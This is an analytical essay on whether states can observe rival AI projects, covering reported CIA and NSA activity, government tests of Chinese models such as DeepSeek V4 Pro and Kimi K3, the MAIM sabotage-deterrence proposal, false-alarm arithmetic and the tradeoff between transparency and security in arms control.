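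Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a single undisclosed flaw in a popular phone or workplace chat program would be enough to spy on most AI companies. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold expects Chinese laboratories to be harder to infiltrate than Western ones, because China has fewer limits on domestic surveillance and its leading AI companies have close ties to the state. If he is right, China probably knows more about American projects than the United States knows about Chinese ones.

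### Evidence of spying on AI projects

On December 8, 2026, The Washington Post, citing one current and two former US officials, reported that a new CIA unit was sharing top-secret intelligence about China's AI work with leading American developers. According to Stan's *China ‘gravely concerned’ by report of CIA intelligence for US AI labs* (2026), the briefings cover where China is advancing or struggling and which American technologies Chinese spies are trying to get. Two officials named the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's AI business. The Post could not confirm which companies take part or how detailed the material is, and the CIA declined to comment.

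China's foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, said the next day that China was "gravely concerned" and accused American agencies of having "stolen trade secrets from other countries". Mao was answering a journalist's question about the Post's article, so the response does not independently confirm it.

The article is good evidence that the CIA collects information on Chinese AI and has a view of its progress, but much weaker evidence that this view is accurate. An analyst could rely largely on Chinese developers' papers and released models to write a briefing on where those developers are struggling, although the top-secret label suggests that at least some of the material came from spying.

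The briefings are reportedly meant to help American companies keep their lead. So if the CIA learned that a Chinese project was close to a dangerous capability, American developers might hear about it long before the public and might speed up in response.

The briefings may also conflict with American policy. TechSpot's *The CIA is now briefing OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (2026) says that presidential orders from 2014 and 2022 prohibit collecting foreign companies' trade secrets to give American companies a commercial advantage. The CIA would not explain how the briefings fit with the 2022 order. But agencies have long tracked other countries' technological progress, and during the Cold War the CIA gave stolen Soviet weapons plans to American defense contractors. The orders may therefore limit what the CIA can pass to companies more than what it can learn for the government.

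American projects are targets too. On the day the Post's article appeared, the National Security Agency (NSA) said that foreign intelligence services "are actively targeting their models, research, and people", as Lotz reports in *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (2026). The NSA gave no examples, and it had a reason to stress the threat. The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026) reports that the statement appeared to be a response to reports that AI companies had paused cryptography research under pressure from the agency. The NSA denied that it was slowing technology.

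A week earlier, the New York Times had reached a similar conclusion about spying, based on court records and more than 20 interviews. IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026) reports that the Times found spies from Russia and Persian Gulf states, as well as China, targeting leading American AI companies more often and more aggressively, and that corporate competitors were spying too. Meanwhile, the Trump administration had disbanded a Justice and Commerce Department strike force set up to fight technology theft.

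These accounts support the expectation that a large American project would not stay hidden from rival governments for long, but they don't show how much spies have learned. Someone who wants to copy a product will look for different information from someone who wants to know when the next model will be ready. In September 2026, for example, American agencies warned of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" Chinese attempts to distill American models, according to Kelley's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). A developer can use distillation to help it catch up with a model it can already query, but learns little that way about one that outsiders can't use.

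### What governments learn by testing Chinese models

Governments can learn a lot about some foreign models without spying, because Chinese developers often let anyone download their models. In April 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro. On the tests DeepSeek had chosen to report, the model looked about as capable as American models that were two months old. On CAISI's own set of tests, it performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old (CAISI, 2026). An observer who relied on DeepSeek's figures would have thought China was six months closer to the frontier than CAISI's results suggested.

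The gap between V4 Pro and the best American model varied widely between tests. V4 Pro scored 97% on competition mathematics problems, compared with 100% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It scored 44% on CAISI's private programming test, compared with 78%, and about 32% on hacking challenges, compared with 71%. CAISI is part of a government that competes with China, but it chose its tests before seeing the results and checked its setup by reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores.

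CAISI combines the tests by giving each model an ability and each task a difficulty on the same scale. Every 200 points of ability multiply the odds of solving a task by about three:

odds of success = 3^((ability − difficulty) ÷ 200)

GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, V4 Pro would succeed about 7% of the time.

These tests can be quick. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and the British and American institutes published a joint assessment of its hacking ability a week later. They had it attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. GLM-5.2, the strongest downloadable model a month earlier, had reached step 11. K3 completed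 the whole attack once in ten attempts, although nobody was defending the network.

Interpretation took a week, far less than the 6 months assumed earlier, because the testers had the model itself. But the capability already existed by then, and Moonshot planned to let people download K3 by July 27, which gave defenders about four days after the assessment came out.

The tests also cover only what Chinese companies release. The gap between the best internal models could be much smaller than eight months if Chinese developers keep theirs back for longer. Suppose American companies release a model three months after building it and a Chinese company waits nine, the two ends of the range that the AI Futures Project guessed:

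internal gap = 8 − 9 + 3 = 2 months

There is no public evidence that Chinese companies wait this long, but an agency would need information from inside the companies to rule it out.

### Deterring AI dominance by threatening sabotage

Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang propose that states deter one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage any project that comes too close to achieving it. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, MAIM relies on the threat to stop a project before it succeeds, so a state has to know roughly how close a rival's project is to succeeding.

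A state would start by spying on a rival's AI project and might then secretly interfere with training. If that didn't work, it could openly launch cyberattacks on data centers or their power plants. Missile strikes and threats against targets unrelated to AI would come last. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states are already close to this situation, because large data centers are easy to attack. Building them deep underground would take three to five times as long, and rivals could interfere during construction.

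They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human researchers. They describe 10,000 copies of an AI that works 100 times as fast as a person, and suggest that even a tenfold overall speedup would fit a decade of progress into a year. At that rate, the 15 months assumed earlier for interpreting a sign and acting on it would contain more than 12 years of progress, so a state would have to prepare its response beforehand.

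The threat of sabotage is also meant to give states better information about rival projects. A state that could credibly threaten to disrupt a rival's data centers could demand inspections, and the rival might agree in order to protect data centers that only serve customers. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this arrangement to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let each other's unarmed aircraft fly over their territory. They also suggest that AI systems could one day inspect a project's code on site and report only whether the project complied.

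According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, using force to stop dangerous AI projects relies on the assumption that outsiders can detect some level of progress at which stopping a project would prevent the development of smarter-than-human AI.

### Missed advances and false alarms

Arnold thinks MAIM is a useful starting point, but he doubts that states could learn enough about each other's AI projects to make it work. In one of his examples, American agencies notice that China is stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead in AI, but the chips are for a planned national cloud computing service. The United States sabotages the project, and China retaliates. In another example, the agencies miss a powerful new model design, and China gets superintelligence first.

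He gives several reasons why such mistakes are likely. Because algorithms improve, chips and data centers are an imperfect measure of how advanced a project is. An advance could come too quickly for agencies to understand it in time. The work is spread across many organizations, including at least a dozen developers of frontier models in the United States alone. A state that fears sabotage also has a reason to spread false information that makes its projects look less advanced.

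Uncertainty about a rival's progress could cause an attack. If each side believes the other will strike once it suspects a breakthrough, each has a reason to strike first.

A simple calculation shows how serious the problem of false alarms could be. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival is close to superintelligence, and that an agency judges correctly 90% of the time whether the rival is close or not:

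chance of a true alarm = 0.05 × 0.9 = 4.5%

chance of a false alarm = 0.95 × 0.1 = 9.5%

Only about a third of the agency's alarms would be real, even though it is right nine times out of ten. If a second source were equally reliable and made its mistakes independently, 81% of the alarms raised by both would be real. Finding such a source would take time, though, and two sources that relied on the same chip counts would not be independent.

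Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a colleague at the Center for AI Safety, later replied to Arnold and other critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely. But they argue that any race to superintelligence has this problem, and that MAIM would reduce it by giving states agreed steps, better communication and eventually inspections. A state that was unsure could start with a mild response. If the rival then refused all transparency and began protecting its data centers against attack, its actions would be further evidence of its intentions.

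Another critic, David Abecassis, argued that a recursion might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections, going from recursion to superintelligence takes months to years, which they consider plenty of time to disrupt the process.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that vague limits can deter, in response to some critics who think deterrence needs precise limits that everyone knows in advance. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying exactly how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid.

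The first reply is fair, but it does not make a rival's progress easier to see. A state that has prepared for sabotage may also be more likely to act on a false alarm, even if it has milder options. The calculation above is a reason to use those options first. When two in three alarms are false, a missile strike would be reckless, but asking for an inspection would do little harm.

The reply about timing depends on when outsiders notice the recursion. If the recursion took a year and an agency noticed it on the first day, analysts could spend 6 months interpreting the evidence and still leave 6 months to act. If it took 3 months, superintelligence would arrive before the analysts had finished. The recursion might change nothing outside the data centers, so an agency would probably need a source inside the company to notice it that early.

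### Would a superintelligence project stand out?

Katzke and Futerman (2024) are much more optimistic about what rivals could see. In *The Manhattan Trap*, they argue that a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from most civilian AI, and that a country could hardly keep such a project secret. It would need enormous data centers, and rivals could also watch its energy use, supply chains and researchers. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that this could change if developers learned to spread training over many sites or needed much less compute.

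They and Arnold are partly discussing different projects. If a government built a huge new data center and moved the country's best researchers there, foreign agencies would almost certainly notice. Hendrycks and colleagues make the same point about proposals for an American project in the desert. But the leading companies already have huge data centers, so an observer would have to distinguish the final steps toward superintelligence from the companies' everyday research. Katzke and Futerman's argument is much weaker in that case.

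They also argue that monitoring would not have to be perfect to support an agreement. In their example, two countries each score 10 if both hold back from building superintelligence and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. Let p be the chance that the rival holds back:

expected score from holding back = 10p

expected score from racing = 2p + (1 − p)

Holding back is better if p is above 1/9, or about 11%. Even rough monitoring might provide that much confidence.

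The result depends on what a country gains by racing alone. Katzke and Futerman set this at only 2 because they think the race itself could lead to war or loss of control. If racing alone were worth 9, p would have to be above 50%. At 10 or more, a country that cared only about its own score would do better to race, however good the monitoring was. Daley similarly argues that a country that expects a lasting monopoly from a large lead has little reason to join a warning agreement, because warning its rivals would weaken its advantage.

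Katzke and Futerman argue that the country that is ahead faces a problem whether or not its rivals can spy on its project. Rivals that can spy on it may steal enough to keep up, while those that can't may attack it because they fear what it will produce.

### Reassuring a rival without revealing secrets

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman describe a tradeoff between transparency and security. A country won't trust an arms agreement unless it can check that the other side is complying. But inspectors who can see enough to check this may also see weaknesses that their own country could exploit in a war. If inspections would reveal too much, the country being inspected may prefer an arms race.

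The tradeoff is worse for some technologies than others. As Daley explains, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compared missile silos with biotechnology. Silos are large, stay in one place and look different from civilian buildings, so satellites can count them without seeing much else. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector who checks it may learn a company's legitimate secrets.

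AI data centers are large and easy to see, but the same chips may serve customers, train a new model and analyze intelligence for the military. To check that a training run stayed below an agreed limit, an inspector might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The answers could also reveal how quickly a country could gather computing power in an emergency and which sites do national security work.

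Katzke and Futerman think an agreement on superintelligence could avoid much of this if countries kept their largest training sites separate from the chips that run military AI. That would protect military secrets better than commercial ones. Daley points out that even a series of harmless-looking totals could reveal how often a company runs experiments. An analyst could combine those totals with satellite images, hiring and power use to estimate when its next model would be ready.

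A foreign agency trying to give early warning would want that estimate, and so would a competitor. Arnold makes the same point about espionage, noting that a spy who learns how far along a project is may also learn how to copy it.

Daley worries that better AI will make this conflict worse. An inspector's AI could draw more conclusions from the same data, and a future one could draw still more from stored records. A country that feared this would provide less data. The other side would then be less sure that the country was complying and would ask for more access, which would make the country more fearful. Better monitoring could therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

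The main proposed remedy is to design monitoring so that the inspected country can check what inspectors collect, keep and pass on. A chip might prove cryptographically that a run stayed within an agreed limit without revealing anything else about it. Researchers have shown how to measure and reduce leaks of other information in six narrow tasks, but nobody has shown that this would work for a whole agreement against a determined state. These safeguards also would not limit what countries could learn through their own spying.

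Technical improvements cannot determine how much uncertainty a government should accept. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, and inspections would offer both reassurance and opportunities to spy. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven. They never agreed on a number, and that year's treaty did not ban underground tests.

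Opponents of an agreement can also exploit uncertainty by treating every imaginable way to cheat as proof that monitoring is hopeless. Daley proposes that experts from both sides test monitoring methods together before political positions harden. Scientists spent two decades doing this for the later nuclear test ban. He thinks an AI version would need much shorter cycles, and that companies, agencies and independent scientists could begin with unofficial exercises before any treaty exists.
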